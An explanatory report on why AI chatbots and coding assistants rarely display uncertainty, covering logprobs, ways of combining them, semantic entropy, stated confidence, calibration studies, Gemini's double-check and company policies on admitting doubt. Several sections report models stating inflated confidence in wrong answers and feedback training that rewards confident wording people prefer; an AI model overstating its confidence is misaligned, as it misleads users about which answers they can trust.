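# Commercial incentives against showing uncertainty in AI products

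## How is a language model's uncertainty measured?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on these models. Each step yields a probability for every possible next piece of text, so some measure of uncertainty exists for every piece of every answer, but the products almost never show it. The reasons may be commercial. Users may prefer confident answers, a good estimate may require extra computing, and a company may not want to give useful numbers to rivals or to people suing it. Other possible reasons have little to do with money. The numbers may be too inaccurate to be worth showing, or people may use them poorly. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of which measure of uncertainty a product would show, and there are at least four quite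 different candidates.

### Tokens and log probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. The same word can split differently depending on its spelling, its capitalization and whether a space comes before it.

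Before producing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. Software then picks one, usually partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, gives an example in which GPT-4o mini was told to complete a sentence beginning "My least favorite TV". The model gave "show" a probability of 56% and "My" 44%, because it could either continue from "TV" or write the whole sentence again, starting with "My".

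Developers usually get these figures as log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of 100% has a logprob of 0, 50% is about −0.69 and 1% is about −4.6. Taking the exponential turns a logprob back into a probability. Developers get the figures through an API, the interface they use to send requests to a company's model and build products on it. Google's API returns logprobs for the chosen token and its most likely alternatives, as *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explained when the company introduced the feature.

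The probability a model gives each token depends on the tokens before it. The documentation of Together AI, a company that runs open models for paying customers, shows the output for "New York". The token "New" has a logprob of −0.396, which is a probability of 67%. The token "York" has a probability of nearly 100%, because few other tokens were likely after "New". If the right answer were Boston, both tokens would be wrong, but only "New" would look doubtful to a user who saw the probabilities.

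### From fragments to one figure

Most readers don't want a percentage for every token, so a product's designer has to combine them. Suppose a word consists of three tokens with logprobs of −0.05, −0.20 and −1.10, or probabilities of 95%, 82% and 33%. Multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the logprobs. The sum is −1.35, and exp(−1.35) is about 26%, the chance that the model would write exactly these three tokens at this point. Averaging the logprobs instead gives −0.45, and exp(−0.45) is about 64%, roughly a typical probability per token. A cautious designer might show the lowest of the three probabilities, 33%. All three results are calculated correctly, so the "confidence" on the screen depends on which rule the designer picked.

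Designers choose different rules. For an experiment in which 192 people answered medical questions with a model's help, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built displays of the model's uncertainty. For words made of several tokens (their example is "uncertainty", split into "un", "certain" and "ty"), they averaged the logprobs and showed one minus the resulting probability. With the numbers above, a participant would have seen 36% uncertainty, whereas multiplying the token probabilities would have given 74%. *Pisets* (2026), a paper on transcribing lectures and interviews, compared the rules on the output of the speech recogniser Whisper. The minimum and the sum did about equally well, and both did better than the average. This single result from transcription may not carry over to chatbots, but it does mean that averaging can't be treated as a neutral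 default.

Averaging token probabilities corrects for length. As Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the probability of a whole text shrinks exponentially as it gets longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 100-token answer comes out at 37% and a 300-token answer at 5%. Long answers would therefore score badly whatever they contained. Averaging avoids this by assuming that length has no bearing on uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues grant that this has worked in practice but see "little theoretical justification" for it. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If a sentence has nineteen tokens at 99% and one at 5%, the geometric average is about 85%, even if the unlikely token is the dose of a drug.

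### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, but users care about what the text means, and no rule for combining token probabilities solves this problem. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives 50% to "Paris", 40% to "It's Paris" and 10% to "London". The answer "Paris" scores only 50%, which makes the model look unsure of the city. But the model gives the right city 90% in total, and its uncertainty is mostly about phrasing.

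They quantify the difference with entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, which is zero when one option has all of it. Entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and it falls to 0.33 after merging the two that mean Paris. Three years later, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) make the same criticism of token scores in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also lists this problem among the basic difficulties of language models.

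In the television sentence, which came from a real model, the 44% probability on "My" reflected different ways to begin the sentence rather than doubt about any fact about television. Ordinary chatbot prose contains many such choices ("but" or "however", a list or a paragraph), and a display that coloured every low-probability token would colour many of them.

A high probability can also mislead. In another part of its tutorial, OpenAI had models judge whether a short biography of Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer various questions. The models assigned their verdicts probabilities of 99% or more, even for questions the text only partly covered. OpenAI comments that such a figure measures certainty in the classification, not whether it is correct.

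### Four ways to get a figure

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty into four families, based on what they use: token probabilities, the model's own report on its answer, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal states.

Measuring uncertainty from token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. But an outside developer gets them only if the company's API returns them, and Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial APIs typically do not.

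**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. It may be a number, such as "Confidence: 0.78", or a phrase, such as "I am not very sure", which then has to be converted into a score. Both examples come from *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which rates the method's running cost as low to medium. The simplest version adds a few tokens to the answer. Versions in which the model first reasons at length, or lists several candidate answers with a probability for each, add more. The method works with any chatbot because it needs only text. Percentages are awkward in conversation, though, and Tao and colleagues prefer hedges like "probably". They trained a small program to turn hedged sentences into scores. It processed a benchmark's answers in 1.32 seconds, while GPT-5 took more than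 ten minutes.

A model's stated confidence may reflect only a learned manner of speaking. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing in which a wrong answer lost two points. The three formats barely agreed, with a correlation of at most 0.25 between any two, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in more than a quarter of those cases the same model passed on the same question when a wrong answer would lose points. These models had at most seven billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

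**Agreement among repeated answers** rests on the idea that a model with no firm basis for an answer will give a different one next time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked repeatedly for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The paper's method collects ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" land in one group, so differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. The method cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time, so a misconception picked up in training can look like knowledge.

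This is also the expensive method, because ten answers take roughly ten times the output of one, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. It also bills the hidden reasoning of reasoning models (models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer) as output, so the customer pays for that reasoning again with every answer. Comparing ten answers with one another then means checking 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, as Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*. Researchers disagree about how much the comparisons add to the computation, though the ten answers have to be generated either way. Kuhn and colleagues thought they added little next to generating the answers, because a much smaller model can do the comparing. Hoche and colleagues consider the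 comparisons prohibitive at scale, and trained a replacement that processes each answer once instead of each pair.

Measuring uncertainty in longer texts takes even more computation. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. Their 150 claims about 21 people required at least 450 new answers.

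The remaining method is **a small classifier trained on the model's internal states**, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained one to estimate whether a token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. It works while the model is writing, with "negligible computational overhead". The expense is in training it. To get examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up on the web the names, dates and references in a large collection of long answers; a human checker agreed with its labels in 84% of a sample of 50. Examples from one model's answers also worked for training classifiers on other models, which spreads the expense. Phillips and colleagues describe a way to do without such labels, by training the classifier to predict how much repeated answers would disagree.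 The model then has to generate repeated answers only for a single round of training, rather than for every user's question. Both approaches require the internal states, which only the company running a closed model has.

Researchers can't always tell what such a classifier has learned to detect. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict disagreement among a model's repeated answers, and found the earliest layer of the model where the prediction worked. In nine of eleven tests on factual questions, the classifier at that layer did no better than a simple program given only the words of the question. Some of the "confidence" may therefore reflect which questions look hard.

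The four methods also don't all measure the same thing. In the same study, stated confidence was almost unrelated to both repeated-answer agreement and the internal classifier, with an overall correlation of 0.086. A label saying "80% confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced the number.

### Calibration

Researchers usually test such a figure by its calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives ten answers at 80% confidence should get about eight right, and is overconfident if it gets only five right. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, so researchers use hundreds or thousands of questions. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the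 gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For example, if three of five answers at 90% are correct and two of five at 50% are correct, the gaps are 30 and 10 points, and the calibration error is their average, 20 points.

A model that gets six answers in ten right and attaches 60% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures can't help anyone find the four mistakes. Wang and Zhang therefore ask for a second property, that right answers should score higher than wrong ones. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 4 points for stated confidence and 7 for agreement among repeated answers. Stated confidence had the lower error because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is more useful to someone deciding which answer to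 double-check.

### Whole answers, spans and tokens

An uncertainty display is any product feature that shows the user how confident the model is in an output. It can cover the whole answer, a span (a phrase, claim or passage with its own confidence figure) or single tokens. Villavicencio and colleagues built one display of each kind for the same answers, and participants reacted differently to them. The whole-answer version was a bar with one percentage. The span version was a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The token version merged word fragments into whole words and gave less probable words a darker red background, with a slider that let the reader hide everything below a chosen level.

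The bar and the diagram used stated confidence, while the red shading used token probabilities. Designers usually match the source to the level of text in this way, but they can also combine token probabilities into a figure for a sentence or a whole answer, which requires choices about averaging and multiplying.

A single uncertainty score for a whole answer combines statements that differ widely in reliability. A reply about food poisoning may be reliable in its general advice but unreliable on one detail about listeria, and a single percentage doesn't show the reader which part is in doubt. Scoring each token locates the uncertainty precisely, but the scores also vary with the choice of wording. Scoring spans of text is a compromise that requires deciding where each claim starts and stops. Obeso and colleagues score only items with clear boundaries, such as names and dates, and give each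 the highest score of any token inside it. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, and averaging over the phrase would dilute their score.

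## What do chatbots and coding assistants show users today?

Someone who asks a chatbot about food poisoning in December 2026 will usually get an answer, perhaps with links, and a general warning that the chatbot can be wrong. Anthropic's and Google's help pages for Claude and Gemini describe such warnings and links, but don't mention a percentage, bar or shading to show the model's confidence in a particular answer. This is good evidence that the products lack such a feature, but not proof, because a help page can leave out a minor feature. The evidence on ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and coding assistants is thinner, and consists mostly of company policies, terms of use and advice to developers.

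### Warnings and links

Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* explains that Claude can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. Anthropic advises users not to treat Claude as their only source and to scrutinize high-stakes advice. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* says that Gemini can present false information as fact, even about how Gemini itself works, and that the product carries disclaimers for that reason. Microsoft's terms for Copilot state that people should not rely on its output, according to AI Directory's *AI companies warn not to rely on chatbot answers in contracts*.

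These are all general warnings that stay the same whatever the answer. If one answer in twenty is wrong, a user who takes the warning seriously has to check all twenty to find it. A user without time for that can't tell from the warning which answer to check first.

Links are more useful because they belong to a particular answer. When Claude searches the web, it cites the pages it used, and Anthropic tells users to open them because the original may contain context that Claude's summary left out. ChatGPT's search feature puts links in the text and adds a Sources button (The Day After AI, *How Google's Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations*). Gemini used to list its sources in a scrolling row under the answer. Android Authority (2025) reported that Google began replacing the row in April 2025 with a button that opens a separate page, so users needed an extra tap to see the sources.

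A link gives the user a place to check a claim, but it doesn't show how likely the claim is to be right. Two sentences in the same answer can both have links even if the model copied one accurately from its source and misread the source of the other.

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends a stricter use of sources to developers. For documents of more than 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words), developers should have Claude copy out exact quotations first and then work from those. In its example, Claude reviews a company's privacy policy against European and Californian data-protection law and must write "No relevant quotes found" if the policy contains nothing suitable. This is a form of abstention that a reader can check against the document. The technique only works when there is a document to quote, so it can't be used for most casual questions.

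The table sorts these signals, and three others discussed below, by how much of an answer each one covers.

| Signal | Where it appears | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot | Whole product | Nothing in the particular answer |
| Links to sources | Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT | Statement or whole answer | Web pages that the assistant found |
| Double-check colours | Gemini (current status unclear) | Statement | Similarity to Google Search results |
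| Words of doubt | ChatGPT and Claude, as company policy | Phrase, statement or whole answer | The model's own wording |
| Shading by probability | OpenAI's playground, for developers | Token | Token probabilities |

Coding assistants can use uncertainty without displaying it. In its logprobs tutorial, OpenAI suggests that developers of autocomplete tools use the model's token probabilities to decide when to offer a completion. If a tool offered only completions with a probability above 70%, a programmer would see one at 71% and one at 99% in the same grey text, with no way to tell which the model was more confident in, and would never see one at 69%. OpenAI's advice doesn't establish how GitHub Copilot or any other assistant works. Programmers can also catch mistakes by running the code.

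### Gemini's double-check

Gemini's double-check comes closest to an uncertainty display among the signals in the table that ordinary users could see. The user presses a button with Google's logo under a finished answer, and Gemini searches the web, compares its statements with the results and colours some of those statements. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, which uses the feature as an example of good design, lists the progress messages that appear during the check, from "Searching on Google" to "Check completed".

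Green means Google Search found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange means it found content likely to be different, or found nothing relevant. Gemini leaves a statement uncoloured when there isn't enough information to judge it. A coloured statement may come with a link, but The Day After AI notes that the linked page isn't necessarily the one Gemini used to write the answer.

The colours therefore measure agreement with the web, not the model's confidence. A statement could get an orange highlight even if the model gave it a very high probability, or a green one even if the model was guessing. Comparing repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, but a search may, unless the web contains the same mistake. For example, a popular myth could get a green highlight because so many pages contain it.

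Orange is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that a search found pages contradicting the statement or that it found nothing relevant. If Gemini writes that cats are canines (one of Google's examples of a hallucination), the statement could turn orange because pages contradict it. A correct report of what a village council decided in 1974 could also turn orange, because the search may find nothing about it.

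Google has promoted the feature on its safety site as "built-in fact checking". The *Gemini Apps FAQ* describes it only as finding content that is likely to be similar or different. The FAQ's description is more accurate, since Gemini compares texts and leaves the user to decide which one is right. None of these descriptions is dated, so they don't show whether the button still exists in December 2026.

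### Colours for developers

OpenAI's playground is a web page where developers try out models before building products on them. It could colour tokens by probability, and developers could select a token to see the model's alternatives. In *Accessing probabilities of all tokens in a response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes selecting words in the playground to see their probabilities and asks how to get the same figures for a whole response through the API. A follow-up question is about the five most likely options at a given position, which the playground also displayed.

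Ordinary users could also use the display to answer questions they have. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog article, examines what happens when a model has learned both a correct answer and an outdated one, using models from GPT-2 to the GPT-4o series. Someone who reads only the finished text sees one answer, with no sign that the other had a similar probability. The playground can show both answers with their probabilities.

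Developers who can get logprobs can make such a display without the playground. OpenAI's tutorial lists a token highlighter among the things they might build, and ELI5, an open-source tool for explaining model outputs, already includes one. ELI5's *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions* demonstrates it on a model that extracts product properties from a free-form description, shading each token by its logprob. So programming difficulty is unlikely to be the reason chatbots don't colour words this way.

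OpenAI also suggests that developers calculate perplexity, a single figure for a whole text. It is the reciprocal of the typical probability per token, so an average logprob of −0.45, or about 64%, gives a perplexity of about 1.6. A lower perplexity means the model is more confident, and a model that gave every token a probability of 100% would score 1. OpenAI proposes using perplexity to compare a model's confidence across prompts, which is a task for developers rather than users.

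In its toolkit for people who design AI products, Microsoft recommends *Uncertainty highlighting*, a pattern in which the product marks tokens that the model gave a low probability. The pattern belongs to a guideline on making clear how well a system can do what it does. Microsoft says the pattern may reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that companies should test them on their actual users. Its example comes from 2023 research by Spatharioti and colleagues, and it names no product of its own that uses the pattern. To illustrate the same guideline with a publicly available chatbot, Microsoft uses the double-check feature in Gemini, which is made by its competitor Google.

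### Doubt in words

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to admit doubt in ordinary language. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and the models should now adapt their style to what people prefer.

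Under OpenAI's updated rulebook, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. This rule fits better with treating a phrase like "I'm not certain" as a matter of honesty than as a matter of style, in which case the model should write it even for a user who would rather not read it. If the phrase were only style, a user's preference for crisp answers might be enough to remove it.

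OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, followed by no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Since hedging lowers the rank of a right answer and raises that of a wrong one, the model should hedge only when it has real doubt. A model that added "I may be mistaken" to every answer, much like a general warning, would do badly.

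A later version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that users can override the stronger "user-level" principles only explicitly, while guidelines in the October 2026 version are still defaults that implicit cues can override. If hedging is only a guideline, a shop that tells its customer-service bot to be brief and upbeat might get fewer hedges without ever mentioning uncertainty.

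In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on Claude's character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. The two companies ask for much the same thing on uncertainty. Both policies concern what the model writes, so a product could follow either one fully without displaying a confidence figure.

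Policies of this kind are statements of intent, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In OpenAI's compliance tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, in percent. That score covers the whole Spec, so it doesn't show how often the models admit doubt when they should. OpenAI designed a small GPT-5 reasoning model to admit uncertainty much more often than the earlier o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. The company also wants future models to use outside tools, ask for help or stop when they would otherwise guess.

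When a product expresses uncertainty only in words, users can't tell whether a sentence without a hedge is well supported or the model just writes most sentences that way. A display that gave every claim a confidence figure would at least distinguish "confident" from "no estimate", whether or not the figures were accurate.

### Which figures already exist?

A language model computes token probabilities for every answer it generates. In the television example, a developer could see them through the API, while someone using the same model in ChatGPT saw only the finished sentence. To shade the words, OpenAI would have had to keep the probabilities, send them to the user's screen and choose a rule for combining those of word fragments, but not run the model again. Computing cost is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of shading, although the figures may be too inaccurate or confusing to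 be worth showing. The same is true of the output of a classifier trained on the model's internal states, once a company has paid to train it.

Other figures, such as stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers, require extra output, which costs money. Gemini's double-check needs web searches and a comparison for each statement. Google ran it only when a user pressed the button, which would have kept the expense down, though Google doesn't give that as its reason. Cost could well matter for displays of this kind.

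Developers could see token probabilities (logprobs) in OpenAI's playground and API, but ordinary ChatGPT users couldn't. Trade secrecy is a weak explanation for leaving them out of ChatGPT while OpenAI offered them to developers for the same model. A rival could open a developer account and collect logprobs for the chosen token and several alternatives, which is more information than a coloured word in ChatGPT would have revealed. Companies have since stopped offering logprobs for some newer models, and secrecy is a more plausible reason for those.

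## Are the confidence figures accurate enough to show?

The main technical argument for leaving confidence figures out of a chatbot is that they are too inaccurate. Someone who sees "98%" beside an answer with an 80% chance of being right may check it less carefully than someone who sees no figure. The strength of this argument depends on the model, the questions and the method used to produce the figure. Results from 2023 are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

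### What training on human feedback did

A language model first learns to predict text, and the company then trains it further on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this second stage had made GPT-4's calibration worse. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found the same decline in the token probabilities of Llama-70B, an open model, and offered an explanation. A model learning to predict text does best by matching frequencies. If 70% of similar texts continue one way and 30% another, it should assign them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Feedback training rewards the answer people prefer, so the model does best by putting nearly all the probability on that answer.

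Tian and colleagues then checked whether such models could still state a sensible confidence when asked. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Many closed models didn't provide logprobs, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used how often the most common answer came up as a substitute. Stated confidence often had about half the calibration error of this measure of agreement.

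Much of the gain also depended on the prompt. On the science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.219 for repeated answers and 0.201 when it gave one answer with one probability. The error fell to 0.056 when GPT-4 had to list four candidate answers with a probability for each. With the same prompt, the error was still 0.198 on the misconception questions, where a warning would be very useful to a user.

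### Stated confidence in newer models

By 2025 the comparison had reversed for at least one OpenAI model. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on three sets of factual questions, and on all three, agreement among repeated answers had a lower calibration error than the model's stated percentages. On one set, NQ-Open, the stated percentages were off by an average of 32 points and the agreement rates by 13.

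They also scored the hedges in GPT-5-mini's ordinary answers, the only kind of confidence most chatbot users ever see. On NQ-Open, the hedges were somewhat better calibrated than the stated percentages, with an error of 25 points, but they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the more confident wording 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The right answer had the higher stated percentage 74% of the time.

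Reasoning models gave more accurate confidence figures than other models in the largest recent comparison, though the models tested are now a generation old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. Reasoning models differed most clearly from the rest on LifeEval. In this test, the model is given a person's sex and current age, and has to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability can be calculated from US life tables. The average calibration error was 3.7 points for the five reasoning models and 15 points for the other six. OpenAI's o3 had an average stated confidence of 54.1%, and its guesses had a 54.2% chance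 of being right.

Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to reason first didn't make its stated confidence more accurate. In the 2026 comparison, all eleven models had to reason step by step on LifeEval, so the reasoning models probably did better because of their training, or because they were larger and newer. The group without reasoning training included some small and old models, such as Claude Haiku 3, which stated 80% confidence and was right 53% of the time.

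The same study found that the models' stated confidence rose as questions got easier, but not by enough. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. When a LifeEval guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, while the true figure was 10%. When the guess had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81%, while the true figure was 92%.

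The evidence is thinner for models from the second half of 2026. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it got 83% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence and got 89% right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's average confidence fell to about 88% and its accuracy to 81%, counting only the answers that came with a confidence figure. GPT-5.6-sol still stated more than 90% confidence in nearly all its answers.

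One author ran this test with few questions, and the grading program sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true gaps are probably smaller. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers with a stated confidence figure had a figure of 80% or more, though a provisional regrading lowered that share to about half. Two leading models gave very different figures on the same task, so whether stated confidence is accurate enough to show depends on the model. A product built on Fable 5 would have had a much better case for displaying it than one built on GPT-5.6-sol.

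Part of the difference may lie in training, which companies control. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components in the model that respond to its chosen answer, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration a lot. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an obstacle to fixing the problem through training. A model that starts out giving nearly the same confidence to every answer rarely tries other values, so the training has little to reward. First teaching the model to use a wider spread of figures, based on its own repeated attempts at each question, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained for calibration still made mistakes, but it gave most of them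 low confidence. Training on human feedback can make calibration worse if people prefer confident wording. A company that wanted more accurate confidence figures would have methods to try, though they would require some extra training.

### Asking chatbots how well they did

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, compared chatbots with people, which gives some sense of what counts as inaccurate. Its five studies, run between 2023 and early 2025, used the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tasks were predicting American football results and the Academy Awards, guessing what sketches depicted, and answering two kinds of trivia questions.

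In the sketching game, Gemini expected to recognize about 10 of 20 sketches but recognized fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had recognized 14.4. ChatGPT recognized 12.5 and also raised its estimate afterwards, from 13.2 to 16.1. The human players recognized 12.4 and lowered their estimate slightly, from 13.1 to 12.9.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account, leads with failures of this kind, but the full results are more mixed. The chatbots estimated their scores more accurately than people did in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and less accurately in seven. Claude Sonnet tended to underestimate its scores. On 22 hard trivia questions, it got 16.2 right and guessed afterwards that it had got 15.1.

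A product would need a confidence figure for each answer rather than an estimate of a total score. The researchers also collected these figures, and in the trivia studies the chatbots' figures were close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet did best, giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 65% of the time, and several others were near 50%. People did no better. However, the questions were deliberately hard to look up. Oppenheimer comments in Bittel's article that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and get both the answer and the confidence right.

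### Why the probability of a final answer says little

Token probabilities are very easy to display, but they can be badly misleading even for a one-word answer. In the Ada Lovelace example from OpenAI's logprobs tutorial, GPT-4o judged whether a biography contained enough information to answer each question fully. It answered "True" with a probability of 99.59% for a question about which concepts she had developed with Charles Babbage, although OpenAI describes the coverage as partial. For another partly covered question, about Charles Dickens, it answered "False" with a probability of 99.14%. A user who saw only the percentages would have had no reason to doubt either answer, though two examples can't establish how often this happens.

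Reasoning makes the problem worse. Once a reasoning model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it gives "C" a probability near 100%, whether or not the argument was sound, because almost any other continuation would be odd. That probability measures whether the answer matches the reasoning. Michael and colleagues warn of this bias in their comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence in GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence and were often slightly less well calibrated.

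*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability of the eventual answer through the reasoning of several open models. In most cases, a single sentence takes the model from no clear favourite to its final answer, so any uncertainty comes before that sentence. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached this point after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text after it had little effect on the answer.

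*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested the explanation directly on open models that answer questions about images. It scored each confidence measure by how well it picked out wrong answers to discard, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. For one model, the probability of the answer scored 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. The researchers then blanked out every mention of the final answer in 3,900 pieces of reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The score rose to 0.48, compared with 0.21 when they blanked out the same number of random tokens. So the mentions of the answer in the reasoning caused most of the loss.

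Agreement among repeated answers mostly avoids this problem, because the model reasons afresh on each attempt and may reach a different answer. Welch and colleagues compared an ordinary version of a model with one trained to reason. On mathematical questions with images, accuracy rose from 64% to 80% with reasoning. The score for the answer's probability fell from 0.43 to 0.01, making the probability useless, while the score for agreement among ten answers rose from 0.35 to 0.77. But in identifying breeds of cats and dogs, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the score for agreement got worse too.

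This gives companies a fairly good technical reason not to colour a reasoning model's final answer by token probability. Agreement, the most reliable measure, needs more computation. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that may need less. It computes confidence from the reasoning alone, which takes one extra line of code for models that mark where their reasoning ends. If a company hides the reasoning, it can still use this method, but outside developers can't.

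### Scoring each claim

Amazon researchers have built the most promising system for long answers so far, described in *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). It is a small program that reads a model's internal states without changing the model. It can mark up to 32 spans of an answer, giving the start and end of each and an uncertainty between 0 and 1. Spans can overlap, as claims in ordinary sentences often do. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", the ideal output would give "Polish physicist" a low uncertainty and "1901" a high one, since she won in 1903.

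To train SpanUQ, the researchers needed an uncertainty value for hundreds of thousands of spans. They had a model answer each question once, then 20 more times with some randomness. A second model split the first answer into claims and checked each claim against the 20 others. A claim's uncertainty is the share of answers that contradict it, among those that mention it. If 12 answers support a claim, three contradict it and five don't mention it, the uncertainty is 3/15, or 0.2. SpanUQ learns to predict this value from a single answer, and making the prediction adds less than 3% to the model's running time.

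In tests on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, SpanUQ compared spans that the repeated answers mostly contradicted with spans they mostly supported. It gave the contradicted span the higher uncertainty 94% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's stated confidence and 60% for token probabilities. These comparisons favor SpanUQ a little because it was trained on labels of the same kind. In a fairer test, people checked whether 2,000 spans were factually correct and judged 18.6% of them wrong. Among the 80% of spans that SpanUQ rated least uncertain, 10.5% were wrong.

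Suppose a product used these scores to highlight doubtful claims, and 186 out of 1,000 claims were wrong. Highlighting the 200 most uncertain claims would catch 102 of the errors and miss 84, and about half the highlights would fall on correct claims. A reader who checked only the highlighted claims would find 55% of the errors by checking a fifth of the claims. With stated confidence in place of SpanUQ, the same amount of checking would find about 30%, and checking claims at random would find 20%.

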